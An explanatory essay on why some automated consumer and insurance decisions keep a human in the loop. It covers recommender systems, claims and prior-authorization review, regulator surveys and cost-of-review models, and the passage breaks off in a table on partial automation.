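# Why some automated consumer and insurance decisions keep a human in the loop

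## What it means to keep a human in the loop

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, such as choosing which products to show a visitor to an online shop or settling an insurance claim. The decision is fully automated if it takes effect without any employee looking at the individual case. A firm keeps a human in the loop when one of its employees or contractors must act on a case before the outcome takes effect. Shops generally automate their product rankings fully, while insurers usually involve a person before refusing a claim.

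*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person in the loop has to prevent unintended harm; to the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person authorizes consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the system. Writers therefore use it loosely, sometimes for anyone who could step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on how to classify human involvement in AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a stricter test, under which a person is in the loop only if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A customer or regulator can ask a firm whether it meets this test without knowing anything about its software.

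### A shop ranks products for a visitor

Shopify supplies the software behind millions of merchants' online storefronts and runs its own shopping app. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the app recommends products. When a buyer opens the home feed, the request includes up to 100 of their past clicks, cart additions, favorites and purchases, with the timing of each. The buyer hasn't typed anything, so the software has to infer what might interest them from this history alone. A model generates 200 candidate products, other programs add more, and further ranking stages order the whole pool. The buyer sees the top of the list and clicks, buys or scrolls on. The system adds any click or purchase to the history it uses for the next list.

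The scores in the middle of this process are mostly predictions of behavior, and the resulting list serves the shop's interests as well as the visitor's. In the usual design, as *E2E-GRec* (2025) summarizes it, one stage picks a small set of candidates out of billions, a ranking stage scores them to raise measures such as click rate, and a re-ranking stage adjusts the order for business aims that include diversity, fairness and revenue. Shops also mix advertisements into the same list. The production system behind *UGR* (2026), another recommendation model, adds an item's recommendation score to its advertising value and ranks items by the sum.

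All of this happens too fast for an employee to take part. Shopify's catalog holds billions of products, about a sixth of its product records change every day, and a search must return results within tens of milliseconds. *MUSE* (2025), which describes part of the advertising system at the Chinese marketplace Taobao, gives a few hundred milliseconds as the typical limit for large recommenders. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao's video feed receives billions of requests a day.

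Employees instead work on the system as a whole. At Taobao, they monitor daily figures and use a dashboard to adjust two settings in one part of the feed: how long a category must have been absent from a user's feed before it counts as new, and how much of this new material the system adds. Fan and colleagues call the dashboard work a "human-in-the-loop step", but it does not qualify as one under Baum and Laux's test because the feed keeps running whether or not anyone opens the dashboard.

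In this process, the software recommends products and the customer decides whether to buy them. The software is often wrong about what people want. In tests by Kangaspunta and colleagues, the first fifty suggestions from their fine-tuned models included, on average, only about a quarter of the products that buyers purchased in the following week.

That power is limited because visitors choose only among the products displayed, and the ranking alone determines which products are not shown. Taobao's ranker scores hundreds of items for each request, and many of them never appear. A visitor can still search for an item the feed left out, but the merchant who sells it cannot make the visitor look.

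### An insurer handles a claim

A home insurance claim typically goes through four steps, which the insurance primer *Loss or Claim Adjustment* lists as notice of loss, investigation, proof of loss, and payment or denial. NAIC's *Navigating the Claims Process* (2017), a consumer guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes the process after a storm. The owner photographs the damage and reports it. The insurer sends an adjuster to walk through the house and document the loss, then uses that record to work out a settlement. The money may arrive in several checks, beginning with an emergency advance. An owner who thinks the insurer was slow or careless can complain to the state insurance department.

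The adjuster also has to establish whether the policyholder is eligible for payment, according to the legal information site FindLaw. Eligibility can depend on a date, such as the day a policy lapsed, or on something much harder to establish, such as whether the loss happened.

Software can handle much of the insurance claims process. Lemonade, a US insurer that sells renters, homeowners, pet, car and life cover, describes a claims bot named AI Jim in its 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*. The bot takes the first notice of loss 96% of the time, and software handles roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. Claims that raise concerns, or that the bot has no authority to settle, go to human claims experts, whom the software selects by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. A rule that sends some cases to a person and lets software settle the rest is called routing.

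Health insurers often decide whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it, a process called prior authorization. A doctor's office or the patient sends a request, and the insurer checks whether the plan covers the service and, in many cases, whether the patient medically needs it. The check for medical need is called utilization review, and insurers make it before, during or after treatment. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from a US health policy organization, notes that state and federal definitions of utilization review differ. If the insurer refuses coverage, a patient with private insurance can appeal to the insurer and then seek an external review by a body independent of the plan.

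An approval at this stage is not final, because the insurer decides again whether to pay when the bill arrives. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) describes a New York woman whose insurer approved her stay at an inpatient treatment center. The center later billed her for more than $12,000 that the insurer had not paid. The insurer had warned in its approval letters that authorization did not guarantee payment, and it said the services she received did not match the care it had authorized.

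The biggest difference between the two processes is that a refusal takes effect unless the claimant contests it. A claimant who does nothing goes without the money, or without cover for the treatment, whereas a visitor can ignore a recommendation and be no worse off. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* observes that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, so the insurer's answer is usually final.

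An adverse decision refuses, reduces, delays or ends something the person asked for, and a refusal is the clearest example. Users don't request anything from the home feed, so there is nothing to refuse. Decisions on insurance claims are also consequential decisions, which concern access to, or the terms of, something important such as insurance, credit or health care, although laws define that term differently.

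### The places a person can occupy

A firm can place people at several points in an automated process. These points differ in when the person acts and what happens if the person does nothing.

| Place | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding every case | Before each outcome takes effect | No case gets an outcome |
| Deciding routed cases | Before the outcome, in the cases a rule selects | Those cases wait, and software settles the others |
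| Auditing samples | After the outcomes have taken effect | Every outcome stands, and a faulty rule goes on producing more |
| Hearing appeals | After someone contests a decision | The original decision stands |
| None | Never on a single case | The software's output takes effect |

Baum and Laux call a person a gate if the process cannot continue without their action, and a switch if they can only interrupt it. If an insurer's software schedules a refusal for the next morning and gives an employee until then to object, the employee is a switch. The arrangement resembles a sign-off, but the refusals still go out on a day when nobody has time to look. If the software cannot send the letter without the employee's approval, the employee is a gate, even if the approval has become routine. An audit can correct later cases, but it comes too late for the cases in the sample unless the firm holds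 back its decisions until the audit is over. The dashboard at Taobao sets limits in advance, and the software then runs alone within them.

A person is in the loop only if they decide every case or the cases routed to them. Human review is broader and covers any examination of an individual case by a person, whether before the decision takes effect or after a complaint. An insurer could therefore truthfully promise human review even if software refused every claim, as long as a person heard the appeals. Anyone reading such a promise needs to know when the person gets involved.

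Firms can also combine several forms of human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering them according to the stakes, with managers setting objectives and reviewing overall performance, staff monitoring the running system and stepping in on exceptions, and a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or involves a vulnerable customer.

Two rates help describe what the people in the loop do. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the software's output. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the insurer or an outside body reverses. The two rates cover different groups of cases, since the overturn rate leaves out decisions that no one appealed.

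A person can also be in the loop without meaningfully reviewing the decision. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in applications of language models, separates ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Nominal review is ceremonial, since the person who signs off has no real chance of changing the outcome. Recent lawsuits accuse health insurers of something close to this. According to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, the industry maintains that medical professionals already review denials of prior authorization, while the suits allege that companies denied claims within seconds.

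Review can fail because reviewers lack time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who has enough time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. A claims reviewer who opens a file already marked for refusal is in a similar position, but cockpits and claims offices differ enough that the comparison needs its own evidence.

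### Approving a claim and refusing one

An insurer can automate its approvals and leave its refusals to people. The phrase "automating claims" obscures this distinction, which matters a good deal to the claimant. In such a system, the software immediately approves any request that meets the criteria and passes the rest to a person, who may approve or refuse them.

US health insurers broadly describe their practice as automating approvals while having clinicians review denials made on clinical grounds. In AHIP's *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization*, a pledge the industry's trade group announced in June 2025, insurers committed to answering at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time in 2027, provided the requests included all the clinical documents. They also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request not approved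 for clinical reasons. The American Medical Association's account of the pledge quotes AHIP as saying that this commitment reflects existing practice. AHIP also told state regulators, in a slide deck quoted in Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025), that insurers would use AI to speed up approvals and would not issue denials based on medical necessity without a clinician's review. KFF notes that insurers have long used simple decision trees to generate approvals, and some state laws now allow only a clinician to deny a request.

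The 80% in these promises is a share of approvals, so it does not set how many requests an insurer approves. The promise of review applies only to refusals on clinical grounds. An insurer may also refuse a request because the plan excludes the service, and the promise does not apply then, even though the patient is equally without cover. KFF makes the same distinction about state laws on utilization review, which do not necessarily apply to such administrative refusals.

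If software pays half of what a claimant asked for, it also refuses the other half. The insurer may count the claim as settled automatically, but the claimant has received an adverse decision that no employee looked at.

In a blog post, Lemonade (2021) said that it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would, and that human investigators review the claims its facial recognition software flags. Mind Matters (2021), a website that covers AI, quotes the company's further explanation that its chatbot could reject a claim "based on rules", which Lemonade did not consider a decision by AI. The difference may matter to an engineer, since a fixed rule gives the same answer every time and a learned model may pick up biases from its data. But in either case, a claimant whom the chatbot turns down has had no human review. Full automation therefore has to include rule-based software,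 some of it decades old, as well as anything a firm would call AI.

Whether a decision needs a person, and in which of these places, depends on how much harm an error would do, who would bear it, and what the law requires.

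## Which decisions firms automate and which they leave to people

Few companies publish how they divide decisions between software and staff, but US regulators have asked insurers about it. Between 2021 and 2025, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) surveyed auto, home, life and health insurers on behalf of states with the legal power to examine companies' conduct. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the four surveys and counts 193 auto, 194 home, 161 life and 93 health insurers among the participants.

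All the answers are self-reported. The states agreed not to use the life and health insurers' answers to judge whether a company was complying with the law, which gave those insurers less reason to distort them. But the NAIC publishes only combined results, so outsiders cannot check any one company's answers against what it does.

### Three levels of automation

Insurers sorted their models by how much influence each one has on a decision. NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* defines three levels. An automation model acts without human intervention. An augmentation model suggests an answer to a person, who decides. A support model provides information without suggesting a decision. When a homeowner claims for a damaged roof, for example, an automation model might send the payment, an augmentation model might recommend a payment to the adjuster, and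 a support model might measure the damage in a photograph.

These levels describe models, and a model classed as automation may handle only one step of a decision. Life insurers classed 11 models as automation but used them as inputs to approvals and denials they described as non-automated. Presumably those models calculate a score without human help, and an underwriter then decides.

The table shows what insurers reported for particular tasks. Underwriting is the decision whether to cover an applicant and on what terms. A risk class is a group of applicants whom the insurer treats as equally risky. The home figures come from *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, a memo by Gaffney (2023), the Vermont commissioner who led the survey work. The auto figures come from *NAIC survey*, a news report by Hilton (2023), and the health figures come from NAIC's *Health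 Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The life figures count models and leave out those that insurers classed as "other".

| Task | Survey | What insurers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting online advertising | Home, 2023 | One of the two marketing tasks where automation was most common |
| Winning and keeping customers | Home, 2023 | Mostly augmentation |
| Accepting or declining applicants | Life, 2023 | 29 automation, 11 augmentation, 4 support |
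| Assigning applicants to a risk class | Life, 2023 | 29 automation, 6 augmentation, 3 support |
| Underwriting as a whole | Home, 2023 | About half automation, a third support, a sixth augmentation |
| Setting pricing assumptions | Life, 2023 | 5 automation, 24 augmentation, 17 support |
| Sorting incoming claims | Home, 2023 | Over 60% augmentation |
| Estimating losses from images | Home, 2023 | Over 60% support |
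| Referring claims for fraud investigation | Home, 2023 | Mostly augmentation |
| Approving or denying claims | Auto, 2021 | 9 insurers used AI for approvals, none for denials |
| Ruling on prior authorization, individual plans | Health, 2025 | 29 companies had AI in production for approvals, 4 for denials |

### Underwriting and claims

Firms automate some serious decisions as well as trivial ones. Online advertising decisions are trivial, but underwriting decisions are serious because a person who cannot get life insurance may leave a family unprotected. Life insurers nevertheless reported more automation than augmentation and support combined, both for accepting applicants and for assigning them to a risk class. They keep people more involved in marketing, where mistakes matter less. *NAIC survey reveals continued growth of AI*, a summary by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, notes that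 life insurers generally use models to augment marketing and typically automate underwriting.

The person in marketing probably does a different job from the underwriter, though. A marketing manager who accepts a model's suggestion about which group of customers to approach may decide for thousands of people at once, while an underwriter who accepts one decides for a single applicant. The manager's involvement counts as augmentation in the survey, but it does not put a human in the loop for any individual customer.

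The NAIC also asked life insurers about automated approvals and denials in a single question, so all 29 automation models could be approving straightforward applicants and passing everyone else to an underwriter. Insurers have a reason to design them that way. They reported 32 automation models meant to issue policies faster, and only an approval leads to a policy.

The evidence that software is used in refusals is clearer for home insurers. Most of the underwriting uses they reported in 2023 involved either checking policy details or denying applications. The denial uses include models that deny an application automatically and models that advise a person who may deny it. Gaffney's memo combines the two, so it is unknown how many applicants home insurers turned away without an employee looking at the application.

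After a policyholder makes a claim, insurers give software less authority. In the auto survey, 135 of the 193 companies used AI in their claims operations. The most common use, reported by 96 companies, was to give adjusters information. Fifty-eight used it to decide who should handle a claim, and 55 used it to evaluate images of damage. Home insurers most often used AI to sort claims and to recover the cost of a claim from whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. Only a couple were even researching how AI might approve or deny claims.

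These two surveys are dated, because auto insurers answered in 2021 and the technology and its adoption have moved quickly since then. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, who led the health survey, acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that the time between the first survey and the latest distorts comparisons. The definition of AI also changed. Humphreys (2025) points out in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the life and health surveys counted certain long-established statistical models as AI, while the auto and home surveys did not. A rise from one survey to the next may therefore reflect a broader definition as well as greater use.

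Even in 2021, when auto insurers reported no AI denials, fifty of them used AI to determine settlement amounts, which can include partial refusals. NAIC's definition of AI, like Lemonade's, also excludes fixed rules, so an insurer whose software refuses every claim filed after a policy has lapsed could truthfully report that it uses no AI for denials.

Insurers divide the work in a similar way when they look for fraud. In the individual health insurance market, 29 companies told the NAIC that they used, planned to use or were exploring AI that settles claims automatically when it finds no sign of fraud, and 38 said the same of AI that refers suspicious claims to an investigator.

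### Prior authorization

The most recent US figures come from the health survey, which insurers had until January 2025 to answer and which separates approvals from denials. Of the 76 companies that sell individual plans, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and nine reported the same for denial. Twenty-nine were already using it for approvals and four for denials. The gap was similarly wide in plans for small employers, where 47 companies reported using, planning or exploring AI for approvals and seven for denials.

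One insurer said its model either approves a request automatically or sends it to a person for ordinary review, and is designed never to deny one. Other companies use AI to prepare the file, for instance by finding relevant passages in scanned medical records for a clinician to check. Several wrote that employees make the final decision whenever a clinical decision would deny or reduce a patient's care.

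NAIC also asked each company what share of its algorithms fell into each level, again leaving out some older statistical models. Of 84 companies, 54 put none of their algorithms in the automation level, and 81 put 5% or less there. Only two companies reported a high share, at 75%. The median company put half of its algorithms in support and a quarter in augmentation.

These percentages show little about how many patients' requests software settles alone. An insurer with a hundred algorithms might automate only one of them, but that one might approve most of the requests the insurer receives. One respondent called the question badly worded and asked whether insurers should answer "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?", but NAIC asked for neither.

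The survey's figures for companies using AI are also sometimes confused with its figures for companies using, planning to use or exploring it. The executive summary states that 12% of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations, but that figure includes all nine of the 76 companies that used it, planned to use it or were exploring it. Five of the nine were still at the research stage, and only about 5% of the 76 had it in production. Cole and colleagues make the opposite mistake by describing 84% as the share of health insurers using, planning to use or exploring AI, when it is the share already using it. Humphreys puts the broader figure at 92%.

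The counts are also sometimes inconsistent. When NAIC asked generally where companies had AI in production, it recorded 18 companies for prior authorization, but when it asked about individual plans, it recorded 29 for approvals alone. At least some companies must have understood the two questions differently, so small differences in these tables deserve little weight.

It is hard to tell from the NAIC survey what human reviewers do. When NAIC asked how much human intervention AI results receive, one company replied that its governance committee provides guidance on the use of AI, which does not show who reads a patient's request. Another said that its policy requires human review before anyone acts on output that carries a significant risk of harming patients or members. A third listed tools that time its reviewers' decisions to detect automation bias, so at least one insurer takes seriously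 the possibility that its reviewers simply agree with the AI. A stated human role may be nominal, and insurers did not have to report how often their reviewers changed an outcome.

### Generative AI in Europe

In February 2026 the European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, published a newer but narrower survey, the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), based on responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries. These insurers collect an estimated 80% of the EU's insurance premiums, according to a summary by the consultancy iason, *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of them already used generative AI, which produces text or images, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

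Insurers were using generative AI mainly for internal work. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 64% of the uses were internal, such as analyzing documents, extracting data, writing code and supporting decisions. The other 36% faced customers. Three-quarters of those customer-facing uses were still proofs of concept, according to Lehtmets, who writes about insurance distribution. Together these figures imply that only about 9% of all the reported uses both faced customers and had gone beyond proof of concept.

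The insurers were also reluctant to let software act alone. *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a summary by another law firm, RPC, reports that respondents treated keeping a human in the loop as a core principle and had little interest in using AI agents (systems that carry out several steps toward a goal) in work that involves customers. GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption* quotes EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, welcoming the gradual pace and the "strong human oversight".

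EIOPA's survey covers European insurers' use of generative AI, so it does not measure how many claims or applications software decides. It leaves out older predictive models that approve claims or set prices, though these also matter to claimants. An insurer could settle thousands of claims a day with such a model and still appear cautious in the survey.

Insurers in the United States seem similarly cautious about agents. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), a claims-software vendor's account of an August NAIC meeting, summarizes a talk by Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength. It gives no figures, but Imsirovic said the agents he sees mostly do lower-stakes work, such as research and answering common questions. He expects that to change within a year. He ranked an agent that routes and pays claims as far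 more demanding to govern than software that summarizes a claim for an adjuster, even though both may affect the same payment.

Examinations of insurers may provide better evidence than surveys that collect only totals, because an examiner can ask for records of cases in which a reviewer changed the result. Since March 2026, regulators in 12 states have been testing a set of questions about how an insurer uses and oversees AI, in some cases during planned examinations of individual companies.

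### Lemonade, Upstart and Stitch Fix

Some companies automate more than these patterns suggest, and others less. At Lemonade, software handles about 55% of claims alone. Few home insurers came close to that in 2023, when only two of those surveyed even used AI to determine a settlement amount. Claims decisions are consequential, so high stakes alone cannot explain why most insurers involve people.

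Lemonade's figure is a share of claims, however, so a claim for a stolen bicycle counts as much as one for a house fire. If the software settles mainly small claims, it controls much less than 55% of the money. The figure covers all claims handled without an employee, and some of these may have been refused, because the chatbot can reject claims using fixed rules.

Upstart's software assesses borrowers for banks and other lenders in the United States. The company reported that about nine in ten loans on its platform in 2024 went through with no human involvement on Upstart's part. Yet these are often personal loans of thousands of dollars, and a lender that approves the wrong borrower may lose most of the money.

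Upstart calculates that percentage from loans made, so it excludes applicants whom the software turned down and those who gave up when asked for more documents. Like the health insurers' 80% pledge, it measures automated approval. But the insurers also promised that people would review clinical refusals, whereas a lender with a high rate of automated loans could still let software refuse most unsuccessful applicants by itself.

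Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, keeps people involved in a low-stakes decision. Customers fill in a profile of their size, taste and budget, and the company sends them a box of clothes to try on at home. Its algorithms score the stock for each customer, and a human stylist picks the items and adds a personal note. The company still worked this way in 2025, long after other shops had fully automated their recommendations.

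Stitch Fix has explained its use of both software and stylists by what each does well. Software can compare a customer with millions of others, while a stylist can understand a message about an outdoor wedding or a new job and build a relationship that brings the customer back. The stylist is therefore part of what the customer pays for, as well as a check on the algorithm. Mistakes also cost Stitch Fix more than they cost a shop that only displays products, because Stitch Fix pays to ship unwanted clothes both ways.

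Stitch Fix uses a stylist when it chooses what to send a customer. When customers buy individual items on its site, software personalizes the selection and they choose for themselves. The clothes and the customers are largely the same in both cases.

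## Compare the cost of review with the cost of error

Stitch Fix pays stylists to choose clothes, while Upstart's software approves loans of thousands of dollars by itself, so the size of the stakes cannot determine which decisions need a person. Having a person check a decision costs money, and the person will sometimes get it wrong. A firm gains from a review only if the errors it prevents would have cost more than the review does.

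### The review threshold

The comparison needs four quantities. Let q be the probability that the software is right in a particular case, L the loss if the decision is wrong, c the cost of one review, and r the probability that the decision is still wrong after the review. A firm that accepts the software's output faces an expected loss of (1 − q)L. A firm that reviews it pays c for certain and still loses rL on average, for a total of c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

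c + rL < (1 − q)L.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

q < 1 − r − c/L.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the derivation works for any decision that a person could check. L should include everyone's losses, including the claimant's. The table applies the rule to invented numbers.

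| Decision (invented numbers) | L | c | r | Review pays when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | $0.20 | $0.50 | 0.05 | Never |
| Small claim | $60 | $40 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Large claim | $3,000 | $40 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Large claim, less accurate reviewer | $3,000 | $40 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Reviewing the recommendation costs more than the error it might prevent. Even if the software were always wrong and the reviewer always right, the shop would lose 30 cents on every review.

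For the large claim, whether review saves money depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. If the software is right 92% of the time, accepting its output without review costs $240 on average. A reviewer who leaves 5% of decisions wrong lowers the cost to $190, with $40 for the review and $150 for the remaining errors. If the reviewer leaves 10% wrong, the cost rises to $340, and the insurer would do better to accept the software's output without review.

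A larger loss can justify a more expensive reviewer, but not one who is less accurate than the software. As L grows, c/L shrinks toward zero and the threshold rises toward 1 − r but never exceeds it. If the software is right 97% of the time and the reviewer 95%, review makes the expected outcome worse whether the claim is for $3,000 or $3 million.

The formula also applies to nominal review, in which the reviewer signs whatever the software proposes. The error rate stays the same, so r equals 1 − q, and the firm pays c for every case without preventing any errors.

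### What a review costs

The invented $40 is close to a real figure. *Perceptions of prior authorization burden and solutions* (Sahni, Istvan and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of a US prior authorization request at $40 to $50 for a private insurer and another $20 to $30 for the doctor's office or hospital that submits it. These averages cover all submissions, so a request that a clinician has to study probably costs the insurer more.

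Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Drug Prior Authorization*, searched for studies that timed the work on prior authorization requests for drugs and found only 14. The closest to an insurer's review took place at a US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital, where the pharmacy itself ruled on prescriptions from outside doctors. Its staff spent an average of 24 minutes on each of 100 requests that they did not approve, at a cost of $22 per request. In the more reliable studies of physician practices, staff spent 25 to 64 minutes on a request, and the labor cost $21 to $49. Pharmacists at one university health system spent 74 minutes on each appeal, not counting the original request. None of the studies included overhead such as rent, and most looked at a single hospital or state.

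If we count the provider's costs as well as the insurer's, a request costs $70 in total at the midpoints of the ranges that Sahni and colleagues give. With r still at 0.05, the threshold for the $3,000 claim falls only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.93. But reviewing the $60 claim now costs more than the error, so it is never worthwhile.

Insurers may pay only a small share of the cost of review across the US health system. The American Medical Association's issue brief *Combatting prior authorization misconceptions* cites research estimating that utilization management costs $93.3 billion a year to carry out, contest and navigate, of which insurers pay $6 billion. The association campaigns against prior authorization and chose the estimate to support its case. Insurers decide how many requests to review, and they can easily overlook costs that others pay.

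Better technology lowers some of these costs. CAQH (2025), a health care industry group, found in its annual Index that medical plans handled 40% of prior authorizations fully electronically, up from 31% two years earlier. According to slides from CAQH (2026), a provider saves 15 minutes by sending a request in the standard electronic format instead of by fax, email or mail, and the remaining potential savings are an estimated $461 million. Most of these savings are in time spent moving paperwork, but a clinician still has to read the file.

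Cheaper reviews also make more cases worth reviewing. If software that finds the relevant pages of a medical record cuts c from $40 to $10, the threshold for a $300 error rises from about 0.82 to 0.92. The insurer might then keep the same number of reviewers and have them review more cases. The gain disappears if reviewers read only the pages the software picked out and miss errors they would once have caught.

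### Refusing, reviewing or approving

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who worked on machines that read printed characters, analyzed when such a machine should name a character and when it should reject it for someone else to handle. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error. The review threshold above takes the same form when the reviewer is perfect (r = 0).

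Under Chow's approach, a threshold below 0.5, such as the 0.28 for the $60 claim, means that review is never worth its cost for a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error cost the same. Software that picks the likelier of two answers should be right at least half the time. If it were right only 28% of the time, the firm could do the opposite of what it suggested. The 0.28 threshold matters only when there are many possible answers, such as the amount of a settlement.

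In insurance the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, give each its own cost and add a charge for every case that the software refers to a person. Let p be the probability that a claim is valid, A the loss from approving an invalid claim, and R the loss from refusing a valid one. If the reviewer is equally likely to make either mistake, which simplifies their model slightly, the three options cost:

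- automatic refusal: pR
- automatic approval: (1 − p)A
- review: c + r[(1 − p)A + pR]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong approval costs $1,000 and a wrong refusal $3,000, while c is $40 and r is 0.05.

| Probability that the claim is valid | Automatic refusal | Review | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $60 | $92 | $980 |
| 0.50 | $1,500 | $140 | $500 |
| 0.95 | $2,850 | $185 | $50 |

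Setting the cost of review equal to the cost of each automatic option gives two thresholds. Automatic refusal is cheapest when p is below

(c + rA) / [(1 − r)R + rA],

which is about 0.03 here. Automatic approval is cheapest when p is above

[(1 − r)A − c] / [(1 − r)A + rR],

which is about 0.83. Everything in between should go to a person.

The software can thus approve a claim when it is 83% sure the claim is valid, but it should refuse one only when it is 97% sure the claim is invalid. US health insurers likewise report many automatic approvals and very few automatic refusals. If an insurer worried more about paying claims it did not owe and swapped the two costs, it would let software refuse any claim with less than a 17% chance of being valid.

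However, costs alone cannot justify a complete ban on automatic refusals. When a claim is certainly invalid, for instance because the policy lapsed years before the loss, refusing it automatically costs nothing, while a review still costs $40. A firm that promises never to refuse a claim without human review must have another reason, such as the law, its reputation or doubt about how reliably its software can identify invalid claims.

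Kaza and colleagues also drop the assumption that r stays the same however many cases a reviewer receives. In their model, people make more mistakes as their workload grows, so each extra referral slightly worsens the decisions on all the others. For each possible workload, their method calculates how much the firm would save by referring each case. The software refers the cases with the largest savings, and the firm picks the workload with the lowest total cost. They tested the method on people classifying objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, under time pressure. It did significantly better than a policy that used the same estimates of human and machine performance but ignored what the software had observed about each object. Claims work is slower than watching a radar screen, but an insurer that doubles its reviewers' caseload should still expect r to rise.

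### Why average accuracy is the wrong test

Comparing the average accuracy of software and staff can mislead a firm choosing between them, because each average combines easy and hard cases.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Several doctors had independently graded each photograph in the test set. The doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, compared with 4% for an algorithm that graded every photograph. The error rate fell further, to about 3.5%, when the researchers gave some photographs to the algorithm and left the rest to doctors. A hospital that compared only the first two rates would automate the whole task and miss this improvement.

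The improvement had two sources. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs but far more than its average on a small group, where doctors could do better. Automating the easy photographs also freed doctors, so more of them could look at each difficult one. To decide which photographs to automate, Raghu and colleagues estimated how likely the doctors and the algorithm each were to be wrong on each one, and ranked the photographs by the difference. A photograph that both are likely to get wrong may as well go to the algorithm, since a doctor would be more useful on another one.

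Their result applies even if a hospital takes the common view that a machine's mistake is worse than a person's. A hospital that counts each algorithmic error as ten human ones can still automate the photographs on which the algorithm makes no errors.

The same thing happens with the $3,000 claim. Suppose the software is right 92% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on the easy four-fifths of claims and only 64% of the time on the hard fifth. With c at $40 and r at 0.05, accepting every output costs $240 per claim, reviewing every claim costs $190, and reviewing only the hard fifth costs $62. With the less accurate reviewer, for whom checking every claim cost more than it saved, reviewing only the hard fifth costs $92. These numbers are invented too, and they assume that the reviewer does as well on hard claims as on easy ones, which is probably optimistic. But if the reviewer got a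 fifth of the hard claims wrong, the cost would still be only $152.

Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, targets its reviews more crudely. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* explains that traditional Medicare has focused prior authorization on a small set of services with a record of improper payments and unnecessary use. This requires knowing only where errors are common, without modeling individual cases. Private insurers require prior authorization much more widely, and according to KFF's *Are the Tradeoffs from Prior Authorization Worth It?*, some studies support the claim that it lowers costs and others the claim that it raises them. The studies may disagree because review saves more than it costs for some services but not for others.

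A firm with too few reviewers has to choose among the cases where review would save money. The expected saving from a review is (1 − q − r)L − c. With c and r as before, reviewing a $3,000 claim on which the software is 90% likely to be right saves an expected $110. Reviewing a $20,000 claim on which it is 94% likely to be right saves an expected $160, so the reviewer should take the larger claim first, even though the software is more likely to be right about it.

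### When partial automation is cheaper than full automation

The formula treats the software's accuracy as fixed, but a firm can pay for better software. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. The firm picks a level of accuracy, which determines both what the system costs and how much human work it saves. Each further gain in accuracy takes disproportionately more data and computing power, so a good system may be cheap while a nearly perfect one is extremely expensive. The firm should stop improving the software once the next gain would cost more than the labor it would save. People do the rest of the work, and this arrangement can stay the cheapest permanently.

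The best level of automation depends on the number of cases. In the invented example below, having a person handle a case costs $10. A system that can handle 60% of cases costs $100,000 a year, one that can handle 90% costs $450,000, and one that can handle all of them costs $1.5 million.

| Cases a year | People only | Software handles 60% | Software handles 90% | Software handles all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
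| 100,000 | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.55 million | $1.5 million |
| 1 million | $10 million | $4.1 million | $1.45 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 million | $100 million | $40.1 million | $10.45 million | $1.5 million |

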